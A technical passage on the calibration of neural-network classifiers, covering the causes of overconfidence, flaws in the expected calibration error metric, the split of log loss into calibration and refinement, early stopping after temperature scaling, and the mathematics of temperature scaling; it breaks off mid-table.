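In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) found that increasing regularisation turned overconfidence into underconfidence. They penalised the squared length of the weights, which has the same effect as weight decay under plain gradient descent. They compared choosing the penalty's strength by validation error and by validation loss. Both gave nearly the same test performance, but in most settings choosing by loss left the model much less overconfident, and with little data it made the model mildly underconfident.

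Their labels followed the cumulative normal curve while the model used the logistic one, so the model's form was slightly wrong. Without a penalty, the overconfidence at a predicted probability of 0.75 levelled off near 0.001 as the data increased, whereas under Bai and colleagues' formula it would fall to zero. The remaining overconfidence is tiny because the two curves are so similar. With fewer than about 2.4 examples per feature, the data became separable and the weights diverged. A predicted probability of 0.75 then corresponded to a true frequency of 0.5, since only inputs almost on the decision boundary still received an intermediate probability.

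In logistic regression, the number of parameters is also the number of input features, so we cannot tell from the d/n rule whether adding parameters makes calibration worse when the dimension of the data stays the same. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separated model size from data dimension by using a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed. Widening that layer adds trainable weights to the second layer without changing the data.

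They kept two examples per input dimension and varied the network's width. With almost no regularisation, overconfidence was worst near the interpolation threshold, the width at which the network can only just fit every training label. There, predictions made with 0.75 confidence were again correct with probability 0.5. Beyond the threshold, adding parameters improved calibration. Test error also peaked near the threshold. Tuning the regularisation penalty to minimise classification error removed that peak but not the peak in overconfidence, and the network stayed overconfident at every width. When they tuned the penalty to minimise the loss, the network went from overconfident to underconfident as it grew wider.

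This differs from the 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that ECE grew with the depth and width of their ResNets. The two findings can both be true, because Clarté and colleagues' network does not learn its first layer. The result also depends on where a network lies relative to the threshold and how strongly training regularises it, so the number of parameters alone is not enough to predict calibration.

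### The gap between training and test performance

A better predictor is how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, started from an inequality that always holds:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \text{ECE}_{\text{train}} + \left|\text{ECE}_{\text{test}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{train}}\right|$$

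They then made two empirical claims about networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that training ECE is usually close to zero, even in networks that still misclassify many training images. The second is that the difference between test and training ECE is no larger than the difference between test and training error. If both hold, test ECE cannot be much larger than the difference in error.

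Their main experiments used two classes, cars and trucks, from CIFAR-5m, a set of over five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks for 100 epochs each on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and a ninth on a stream of images that never repeated. The ninth network kept a test ECE of about 0.05 or less throughout training, over a wide range of test errors. Among the eight trained on fixed sets, final test ECE increased with test error.

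They also followed a single Vision Transformer (an image network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) as it trained repeatedly on 10,000 images. Before about batch 1,000, its ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images, although its test error was still above 20%. The gap between training and test error then widened, and the network became overconfident. By the end, its training ECE was near zero and its test ECE was close to its test error. The architecture and parameter count stayed the same throughout, so neither can explain the change.

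Both claims have exceptions, as Carrell and colleagues acknowledge. Morosini and colleagues later found networks whose training ECE rose before it fell, which does not fit the strongest form of the first claim. The second claim sets only a ceiling. One CIFAR-100 network measured by Guo and colleagues had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%, a difference of 0.15, whereas the ceiling on its ECE would be 0.28 if it fitted its training images perfectly.

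A memorising network and a logistic regression with ample data are overconfident for the same reason. Both fit their training data better than new data, so their probabilities are too extreme for new data. The size of this gap in fit differs between the two, and for logistic regression more data steadily closes it.

### When minimising the loss is enough

For a network with a small gap, there is a mathematical reason to expect calibration. No real network fully meets the condition for perfect calibration, that no rule for replacing its probabilities lowers its expected loss, so Błasiok and colleagues also proved an approximate version that considers only smooth corrections. Such a correction adds to a prediction v an amount η(v) between −1 and 1, which may change no faster than v does. With two classes, y equal to 0 or 1 and f(x) the predicted probability of class 1, the smooth calibration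 error is

$$\text{smCE} = \max_{\eta} \; \mathbb{E}\big[(y - f(x))\,\eta(f(x))\big]$$

It is zero for a calibrated model, because the errors y − f(x) then average to zero at every level of prediction. The post-processing gap, written pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared error that any smooth correction can achieve. The theorem ties the two together:

$$\text{smCE}^2 \;\le\; \text{pGap} \;\le\; 2\,\text{smCE}$$

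The left half has a short proof. Take the η that attains the maximum, call that maximum β, and add βη(f(x)) to every prediction. The expected squared error changes by

$$-2\beta^2 + \beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(f(x))^2\big] \;\le\; -\beta^2$$

since η² never exceeds 1. (Cutting off any corrected predictions below 0 or above 1 can only help.) A miscalibrated model therefore always leaves a gain of at least β² for a smooth correction to collect.

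For cross-entropy, the corrections apply to the logits, and the most they can lower the expected loss is between 2 smCE² and 4 smCE, where smCE is the smooth calibration error. If no smooth adjustment of a network's logits can lower its expected loss by more than 0.005 nats, its smCE is at most 0.05. The network's predictions may still be far from the true frequencies, because the theorem requires only that smooth adjustments cannot lower the loss by much.

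Błasiok and colleagues argue that good deep networks plausibly meet this requirement. A few extra layers can represent any smooth correction, so if a correction would noticeably improve the test loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. They proved this for an idealised training procedure that minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of the network's complexity. If applying a correction never adds more than one unit of complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ, or 0.05 when λ is 0.0025. The claim that gradient descent behaves like this procedure is a conjecture.

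The theorem concerns the loss on new data, but training minimises the loss on a sample. For binary classification, *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (Futami and Nitanda, 2025) bounds the smooth calibration error on new data by the error on the training set plus a term that grows with the flexibility of the family of models and shrinks with the number of training examples. When the family is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels, that term can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

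The logistic regression in the worked case fails in this way. Rescaling its logits cannot reduce its training loss, but dividing them by 1.24 reduces its test loss. Błasiok and colleagues use the same distinction between training and test loss to explain the history of image classifiers. Engineers trained the networks of 2017 to fit small datasets almost perfectly, so training loss and test loss diverged. Later networks were trained on so much data that the two losses are nearly equal, as they are for language models trained on each text about once.

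### Image networks that are calibrated or underconfident

A large survey supports the claim that newer networks were better calibrated, but it gives less support to this explanation. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. The best included Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which do not rely on convolutions, the small sliding filters of older image networks. The 2017 finding that calibration deteriorates as accuracy improves no longer held across families.

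Within most families, larger models still had a somewhat higher ECE, along with lower classification error. But size did not explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, and making a BiT model larger or smaller did not remove the difference.

The amount of pretraining data did not explain them either. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. More data improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, the ECE for the three dataset sizes was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 in a smaller model, and 0.027, 0.031 and 0.024 in a larger one. Longer pretraining made the models more accurate but slightly worse calibrated.

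If abundant data produces calibration, a roughly 230-fold increase might be expected to help, but two features of the comparison weaken it as a test. First, temperature scaling removes average overconfidence, which is the fault that extra data should reduce, so only the less regular results before scaling bear on the question. Second, whatever their pretraining data, all the models had a final stage of training on the same ImageNet images, during which the gap between training and test loss could reopen. Minderer and colleagues speculated that architecture was responsible.

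Some image networks are underconfident, meaning that their confidence is lower than their accuracy. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested six public models on ImageNet and found underconfidence in the three newest designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |
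| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |

The more accurate model has the higher ECE, contrary to the trend Minderer and colleagues found. Most of the difference comes from the overall level of confidence, since ConvNeXt is the better calibrated of the two after scaling with a single temperature. On ImageNet-V2, a newer and harder set of test photographs, the ECE of the three newest models fell by between 0.022 and 0.037, while that of the three older ones rose. The newer models' ECE fell because their accuracy dropped closer to their low confidence, not because they had become better at judging the harder images.

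Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining, data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and regularisation, and separating the effects of these differences would require training many large networks. Strong regularisation is a plausible cause, because it produced underconfidence in the much simpler models that Clarté and colleagues studied. Among language models, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that some recent models are worse calibrated than their predecessors, and that strong ones are underconfident on unknowable questions.

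The ImageNet pattern also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues retrained four of the architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and retinal scans, using datasets of 780 to about 109,000 images. On all four tasks, the convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were better calibrated than the two transformers, regardless of generation. This reverses the ordering Minderer and colleagues found on ImageNet, so a model's calibration on one task does not reliably predict its calibration on another.

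## Measuring overconfidence and deciding when to stop training

Anyone who plans to rely on a network's probabilities therefore has to check them on data from the intended task. This requires labelled examples not used in training, divided into a calibration set for fitting corrections such as a temperature and a test set used only for the final measurement. The sets must be separate because a correction looks slightly better on the examples used to fit it than on new ones. Both should resemble the inputs the network will receive in use.

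The measurement on the test set has five steps:

1. Record the network's confidence in each top answer and whether the answer was right.
2. Subtract accuracy from average confidence. A positive difference means the network is overconfident overall. With 1,000 examples at a confidence of 0.9, chance alone moves this difference by about 0.01 in either direction.
3. Draw the reliability diagram, and note how many predictions each bin holds.
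4. Compute ECE.
5. Compute the log loss or the Brier score from the full set of probabilities, before and after applying a correction fitted on the calibration set.

In the earlier example with 100 predictions in three bins, 0.12 of the 0.13 ECE comes from overconfidence and 0.01 from underconfidence. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting this split.

### What ECE misses

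A model can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence. In the example, replacing every confidence with 0.70 lowers ECE from 0.13 to 0 and leaves all the answers unchanged, but the probabilities no longer help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, point out that accuracy and ECE together cannot reveal this problem, and that many papers on calibration report little else. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty estimates, makes the same objection using models that ignore their input, like the earlier iris model.

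Unlike ECE, log loss penalizes stating the same confidence for every answer when accuracy differs between bins. Suppose the example has two classes. Stating 0.70 for all 100 answers gives a log loss of 0.611 nats. Stating 0.80 for the 50 answers in the top bin and 0.60 for the other 50, which matches each bin's accuracy, gives 0.587. ECE is zero in both cases, even though only the second separates safer answers from riskier ones.

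ECE also uses only the largest probability in each prediction. Suppose a network predicts (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) for cat, dog and fox on photographs whose true frequencies are (0.70, 0.05, 0.25). Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it has swapped the probabilities of dog and fox, which raises the cross-entropy by 0.32 nats per photograph. Class-wise ECE detects this error because it applies the ECE formula to each class's probability in turn and averages over the classes, which here gives (0 + 0.20 + 0.20)/3, or 0.13. Small values need careful interpretation when there are many classes. Each prediction's probabilities sum to 1, so class-wise ECE can't exceed 2/K for K classes, and even a terrible model scores at most 0.002 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

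Chance inflates ECE as well. A calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 will rarely get exactly 90 right, and the average gap between accuracy and confidence in such a bin is about 0.024. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so chance gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. With ten of these bins, or 1,000 predictions, a calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.024. Splitting the same predictions into 100 bins raises it to about 0.07. Using very few bins can make ECE too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out.

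Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, warn that the inflation can differ between models, which makes rankings by ECE unreliable. Simulations in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) show that the inflation is larger for better-calibrated models. This is because chance raises and lowers the measured gap about equally often when a bin's true gap is large, but can only raise it when the true gap is zero. ECE can therefore understate how much a good correction has helped.

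Berta and colleagues tested how often estimators overestimate *V-ECE*, using cases where the true value was known. They took the predictions of 176 real two-class models, fitted a separate model of how often each prediction was right, and drew new labels from those fitted frequencies. Most estimators that fitted the frequencies and measured the gap on the same examples were too high in 69% to 98% of the trials. Estimators that used separate data for the two steps were too high in 13% to 34%.

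Kumar and colleagues proposed subtracting an estimate of the inflation from ECE. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends this for formal tests, because tests that use uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. A simple alternative is to draw artificial labels from the network's probabilities many times and compute ECE each time. The results show the range of ECE to expect from a calibrated network on that test set.

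Bins of equal width put most of a confident network's predictions in the top bin and leave the others nearly empty. Equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of predictions, reduce this problem. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data from curves fitted to real image classifiers, so they knew the true calibration error. They found that equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width bins, and that the best number of bins depended on the number of examples.

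No choice of bins removes the difficulty entirely, because even the exact, unbinned ECE can jump when predictions barely change. A model that gives every input a 0.5 probability of being positive is calibrated if half the inputs are positive. If the probability falls to 0.499 for the negatives and rises to 0.501 for the positives, the model's top answer is always right but its confidence is only 0.501, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.499. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists this discontinuity among ECE's main defects.

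Some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence is therefore unavoidable. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) derives upper limits on the calibration error of two-class models that hold with a chosen probability for a finite test set. One version assumes a known limit on the total amount by which the true frequency of the positive class rises and falls as the score increases. That total is at most 1 if the frequency never falls as the score increases, which is plausible for a trained classifier.

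### How many errors the test set must contain

When we measure an accurate network's overconfidence, the number of errors in the test set matters more than the number of examples. Suppose a network assigns 0.99 confidence to every prediction. In 100 labelled examples, we expect one error if it is calibrated and two if its error rate is twice as high, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. In 2,000 examples, we expect 20 or 40 errors, give or take five or six, and the difference is clear.

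Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, derives limits of this kind. Let m be the number of labelled examples and ε the error rate. Miscalibration as large as the error rate itself becomes detectable only once mε, the expected number of errors, reaches about 1. Measuring ECE accurately takes far more data, because the gap has to be estimated at every level of confidence. To measure ECE to within δ, Wang's rule is

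$$m \;\ge\; \frac{L\,\varepsilon}{\delta^3}, \qquad \text{which means about } \frac{L\,\varepsilon^2}{\delta^3} \text{ errors}$$

where L limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. With L = 1, the rule gives these sizes:

| Error rate | Precision wanted | Labelled examples | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.02 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 6,250 | 313 |
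| 5% | 0.01 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 80,000 | 800 |

At a fixed precision, measuring a more accurate network takes fewer examples. But a precision of 0.02 is of little use when only 1% of answers are wrong, and the number of examples needed rises quickly as the precision gets finer. These figures are rough because the rule omits a constant factor and assumes that the gap changes smoothly. The rule also covers the worst case, so many real networks will need fewer examples.

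The rule also explains why a test set can be large enough to rank two models by accuracy but too small to rank them by calibration. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, has 14,042 questions. At an error rate of 16% and with L = 1.4, a value Wang estimated from one model's answers, the smallest measurable difference in ECE is about 0.025, whereas two standard errors in accuracy are 0.006.

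Measuring calibration requires labels, because the same set of confidences is compatible with any accuracy. Without further assumptions, neither a model's own signals nor a second model's ratings of its answers can establish calibration. When labels are expensive, in Wang's analysis it is better to choose which confidence levels to label than to sample at random, because the number of labels needed then grows with 1/δ² instead of 1/δ³.

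### Splitting log loss into calibration and refinement

Log loss avoids the blind spots of ECE, but it mixes two faults. A high value may mean that the probabilities are too extreme or that the network cannot tell the classes apart. The two parts can be separated with the same algebra that split expected loss into entropy and KL divergence. Take all the inputs that receive the same prediction p, and let c be the true frequencies of the classes among them. The expected loss on these inputs is the entropy of c plus the KL divergence from c to p. Averaging over all the predictions the network makes gives

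$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, p)\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(c)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The calibration error is zero when p equals c everywhere, which is the strictest form of calibration. The refinement error depends only on which inputs the network groups together under one prediction. Suppose a network gives a 0.7 probability of "cat" to two equally common kinds of photograph, one that always shows a cat and one that shows a cat 40% of the time. The prediction is calibrated, because 70% of the photographs show cats, and the refinement error is 0.61 nats. A network that distinguished the two kinds could reduce it to 0.34 nats. The Brier score splits in the same way, with squared distance in place of KL divergence.

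Berta and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on early stopping, turned this split into something measurable. Let g be any rule that replaces a prediction p with a corrected prediction g(p). The corrected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(c \,\|\, g(p))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[H(c)\big]$$

The second term does not depend on g, and the first is zero when g(p) = c. The best correction therefore lowers the loss by exactly the calibration error and leaves the refinement error unchanged. Błasiok and colleagues' post-processing gap measures the same kind of reduction, but only for smooth corrections.

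The best correction is unknown, so Berta and colleagues approximate it by fitting only a temperature, choosing the one with the lowest log loss. A very flexible rule would fit the noise in a small calibration set. The drop in loss from temperature scaling estimates the calibration error, and the remaining loss estimates the refinement error.

In the example with 100 predictions, the temperature with the lowest loss is 2.16, assuming again that there are two classes, that all predictions in a bin have the same confidence, and that the observed accuracies are the true frequencies.

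| Share of predictions | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss before | Loss after | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.640 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.727 | 0.674 | 0.673 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.678 | 0.685 | 0.673 |
| All | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.674 | 0.589 | 0.587 |

The true calibration error is 0.674 − 0.587 = 0.087 nats. Temperature scaling lowers the loss by 0.084 nats, so this estimate of the calibration error is 97% of the true value. The shortfall comes mainly from the last bin, which was already underconfident and became more so after scaling. ECE falls from 0.13 to 0.02. Most of the original loss, 0.587 nats, is refinement error, which no adjustment of the probabilities can remove.

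When the temperature is fitted on one set of examples and the drop in loss is measured on another, the drop gives an estimate that is on average no higher than the true calibration error and can be much lower. In *V-ECE*, Berta and colleagues tested this on classifiers for tabular data with 3 to 26 classes. Temperature scaling and a more flexible variant recovered a median of 4% to 14% of the calibration error in the Brier score. A decision-tree correction that started from the temperature-scaled predictions recovered 30%. A small drop in loss after temperature scaling therefore shows that overall confidence is about right, but other kinds of miscalibration may remain.

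The improvement in loss is also a better way to compare corrections than the change in ECE, because it includes any damage a correction does to the model's ability to separate the classes. In *CalArena*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) use it as the main measure in a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments. They argue that ECE's sensitivity to design choices is one reason papers have reached contradictory conclusions about the same correction.

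### Why the lowest validation loss is the wrong place to stop

Early stopping means saving the network after each epoch and keeping the version that does best on validation data, usually the one with the lowest log loss. That loss is the sum of calibration error and refinement error. At its minimum, the slopes of the two errors add up to zero. Unless both slopes are zero there, one error is still falling while the other is rising, so the chosen epoch minimizes neither.

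The numbers in this table are invented to show the consequence:

| Epoch | Calibration error | Refinement error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 40 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps epoch 40. If temperature scaling then removes all the calibration error, the final loss is 0.35. Epoch 60 has a higher uncorrected loss, but the same correction reduces it to 0.32. Temperature scaling can correct calibration error after training, but it leaves refinement error unchanged, because inputs that had different predictions before scaling still have different predictions afterwards.

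Berta and colleagues therefore propose to "refine, then calibrate". After each epoch, their method fits a temperature on the validation set and records the loss after scaling. It keeps the model from the epoch where this loss is lowest, along with that epoch's temperature.

They tested the proposal on two image networks, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet (a ResNet with more filters per layer). The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each network trained for 300 epochs, ten times per dataset, with 10% of the training images held out for validation. They compared four criteria for choosing the epoch and applied temperature scaling to the final network in every case, so the differences in test log loss come from the choice of epoch:

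| Network and dataset | Lowest log loss | Lowest Brier score | Highest accuracy | Lowest log loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 1.015 | 1.014 | 1.001 | 0.983 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 0.120 | 0.118 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.122 | 0.120 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.798 | 0.803 | 0.791 | 0.771 |
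| WideResNet, SVHN | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.112 | 0.109 |

Compared with ordinary early stopping, the proposal lowered test loss by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and by 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, with almost no change on SVHN. It also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point. ECE after scaling improved only on CIFAR-100, from about 0.02 to 0.016. Stopping on the plain Brier score did nearly as well on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and Berta and colleagues suggest it for anyone who wants to avoid fitting a temperature every epoch. The Brier score reacts less to overconfidence because its penalty for a wrong answer has an upper limit.

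On tabular data, the benefit depended on dataset size. Berta and colleagues trained boosted decision trees and two kinds of neural network on 196 datasets, using the same criterion to choose both the epoch and the training settings. On the 65 datasets with at least 10,000 examples, the proposed criterion lowered test loss in most cases. On smaller datasets the results were noisy, and the advantage became apparent only with about 1,600 validation examples. Stopping on accuracy often gave a poor log loss even after temperature scaling.

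Refinement error sometimes reaches its minimum before calibration error does. In a theoretical analysis of logistic regression, Berta and colleagues varied the strength of the weight penalty instead of the training time. As the penalty weakened, calibration error usually reached its minimum first when most features were equally informative, and refinement error did when a few good features were mixed with many poor ones. Choosing the penalty by refinement error lowered the loss in both cases, by up to 25% where the two minima were far apart.

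### Noisy labels, ensembles and the limits of the method

The idea of judging a network only after correcting it predates this theory. Ranjan, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Hoc Reversal*, compared networks before and after temperature scaling, weight averaging across epochs, and ensembling. These steps often reversed the ranking of epochs, especially when labels were noisy. With about 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, a single ResNet-18 had its lowest test error at around epoch 5, while an ensemble of weight-averaged networks had its lowest at around epoch 60. The best-fitting temperature rose during training, a sign of growing overconfidence. On a set of satellite images, choosing epochs by the performance of the final ensemble cut test error by more than three percentage points. Temperature scaling doesn't account for all of that improvement, since weight averaging and ensembling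 change the predicted classes.

The same principle can make temperature scaling unnecessary. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) chose the stopping epoch by the loss of the whole ensemble. Training ran longer, and the individual networks sometimes became less accurate and worse calibrated while the ensemble improved. Fitting a temperature to the ensemble afterwards did not significantly improve it further.

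Without the second step, refining first can leave the network more overconfident than ordinary early stopping would, because the chosen epoch often comes after the validation loss has begun to rise. Refining first also takes more computation, since training has to continue past the usual stopping point. The size of the gain depends on the learning-rate schedule and the regularisation. Berta and colleagues turned off weight decay to exaggerate the effect in their most striking plot, where the two errors reach their minima far apart.

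Small validation sets are the main practical limit, because the same examples are used to select the epoch and fit the temperature. Berta and colleagues found that fitting and scoring the temperature on the full validation set worked as well as cross-validation on the larger datasets, probably because there is only one number to fit. With fewer examples, they suggest cross-validation or a more strongly regularised correction. Temperature scaling does not fully recover the calibration error, but this matters less for choosing an epoch than for measuring calibration. If the final model will use temperature scaling, the loss after scaling is the quantity to minimise, even if it differs from the true refinement error.

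## Fitting a temperature after training

Temperature scaling divides every logit a network produces by the same positive number T, so the corrected probabilities are

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature T above 1 makes every prediction less confident, and a T below 1 makes every prediction more confident. Neither changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

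### The algorithm

The procedure that Guo and colleagues described in 2017 has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that none of its weights change.
2. Run it once on the calibration set, and store the logits and the correct label of each example.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest log loss on the stored logits.
4. At test time, divide the logits of each new input by that T before applying softmax.

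After the second step, the network is no longer needed, and the solver only has to find one number, the temperature. Guo and colleagues' solver found it in about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

The calibration set can be the validation set that engineers used to choose training settings. The training set is unsuitable because, if the network has fitted all its training labels, fitting T on them would push T towards 0 and make the network even more overconfident.

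If a system outputs probabilities but not logits, the logarithms of the probabilities work equally well, because they differ from the logits by a constant that cancels in the softmax. Temperature scaling then amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and dividing by the sum. Information is lost only if the computer has rounded a probability to exactly 0 or 1. *CalArena* (Berta et al.) compared logits with log-probabilities on image classifiers and found that log-probabilities were never significantly worse.

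In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea behind temperature scaling to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who multiplied the log-odds of two-class forecasts by a fitted coefficient and tested whether it differed from 1. A coefficient between 0 and 1 meant that the forecasts varied too much and so were overconfident. Medical researchers still use versions of this test. In 1999, John Platt introduced Platt scaling for support vector machines, two-class classifiers whose scores are not probabilities. Guo and colleagues dropped Platt scaling's added constant and applied a single factor to all K logits.

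The name "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where a state with energy E has probability proportional to e^{−E/T} at temperature T. The logit corresponds to −E. People adjust the same parameter by hand when they generate text with language models.

### Why there is one best temperature

The mathematics is simpler in terms of β = 1/T. Write z_{ik} for the logit of class k on calibration example i, and y_i for the correct class. The log loss is

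$$L(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log \sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}\Big]$$

and its first two derivatives are

$$L'(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_k p_{ik}\, z_{ik} - z_{i,y_i}\Big], \qquad L''(\beta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_{p_i}(z_i)$$

where p_i is the corrected prediction for example i. The second derivative is an average of variances, so it is never negative and the loss is convex in β. Any search that keeps going downhill will reach the minimum. The loss is not convex in T itself, because it flattens out towards log K as T grows, but it still has only one minimum.

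At the minimum the first derivative is zero. Multiplying it by β and rearranging gives

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H(p_i)$$

The left side is the observed loss. The right side is the average entropy of the predictions, which is the loss we would expect if the labels occurred with the predicted probabilities. An overconfident network's observed loss is higher than its expected loss, and the best T makes the two equal.

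Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 4 on every prediction, so its confidence is always 0.98, but only 80% of its answers are right.

| T | Confidence | Observed loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 2.89 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.80, which requires a margin of log 4, or 1.39. Dividing the original margin of 4 by 1.39 gives a T of 2.89, which lowers the loss from 0.82 to 0.50.

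We can also use the last two columns to search for the best T. If the observed loss is above the expected loss, T is too low, and if it is below, T is too high. Starting from an interval that contains the best T, we test the midpoint, discard the half that T can't be in, and repeat. Thirty repetitions narrow the interval by a factor of about a billion.

The comparison can also reveal faulty software. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found that Guo and colleagues' published code had a convergence problem. In 1,365 experiments on classifiers for tabular data, the code raised the average test loss by 0.028 nats, while a version using bisection lowered it by 0.015. Guo and colleagues have since fixed the code.

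### What a temperature does to entropy

Raising T raises the entropy of a prediction unless all its logits are equal. The derivative of the entropy with respect to β = 1/T is −β times the variance of the logits, which is never positive. For the photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0, entropy rises from 0.27 nats at T = 1 to 0.75 at T = 2 and 1.04 at T = 5, approaching the maximum of 1.10. Mattei and Loureiro point out that most other reasonable measures of spread also rise with T.

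Temperature scaling preserves the order of the class probabilities for each input, but it can change a class's average probability over many inputs. Suppose a network gives 40% of photographs a 0.999 probability of showing a cat and the other 60% a probability of 0.17. The average is about 0.50. With T = 3, the two probabilities become 0.91 and 0.37, and the average rises to 0.59. Anyone who uses this average to estimate how common a class is should therefore check it again after scaling.

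There are other ways to raise entropy, such as averaging each prediction with the uniform distribution. Temperature scaling is the one that changes the prediction least, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose we want the distribution q that has a given entropy h and is closest to the original prediction p:

$$\min_q \; \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \quad \text{subject to} \quad H(q) = h$$

With the entropy fixed, this is the same as maximising the sum of q_k log p_k. Using T as the Lagrange multiplier for the entropy constraint and μ for the requirement that q sums to 1, we get

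$$\log p_k - T(\log q_k + 1) - \mu = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}$$

which is temperature scaling. The theorem, which dates back at least to 1978, requires that p has a single most likely class and no zero probabilities.

In Mattei and Loureiro's example, the prediction is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and the target entropy is 0.9 nats. Temperature scaling reaches this entropy at a T of about 2.7, giving (0.62, 0.26, 0.12), with a KL divergence of 0.34 from the original prediction. Averaging the prediction with the uniform distribution to reach the same entropy gives (0.64, 0.20, 0.16), with a KL divergence of 0.38. Averaging loses more of the original distinction between the two less likely classes.

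Guo and colleagues derived temperature scaling differently, by maximizing the total entropy of the predictions on the calibration set while requiring the average logit expected under the predictions to equal the average logit of the correct class. This requirement is the same as setting L′(β) to zero. Suppose there are two classes, every example has a logit of 4 for the predicted class and 0 for the other, and the predicted class is correct 80% of the time. The correct class then has an average logit of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so the predicted class must have an average probability of 3.2/4 = 0.8. Entropy is highest when every example gets that probability. Temperature scaling therefore uses the calibration labels only to find the average logit of the correct class, and otherwise leaves the predictions as spread out as possible.

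### Corrections with more parameters

A single temperature cannot fix a fault that affects only some classes, such as assigning too much probability to "dog". Guo and colleagues therefore also tested two more general corrections. Matrix scaling replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a K × K matrix and b adds a constant to each class's logit. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of W, so each class gets its own factor and constant.

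| Correction | Fitted numbers | With 10 classes | With 100 classes | With 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
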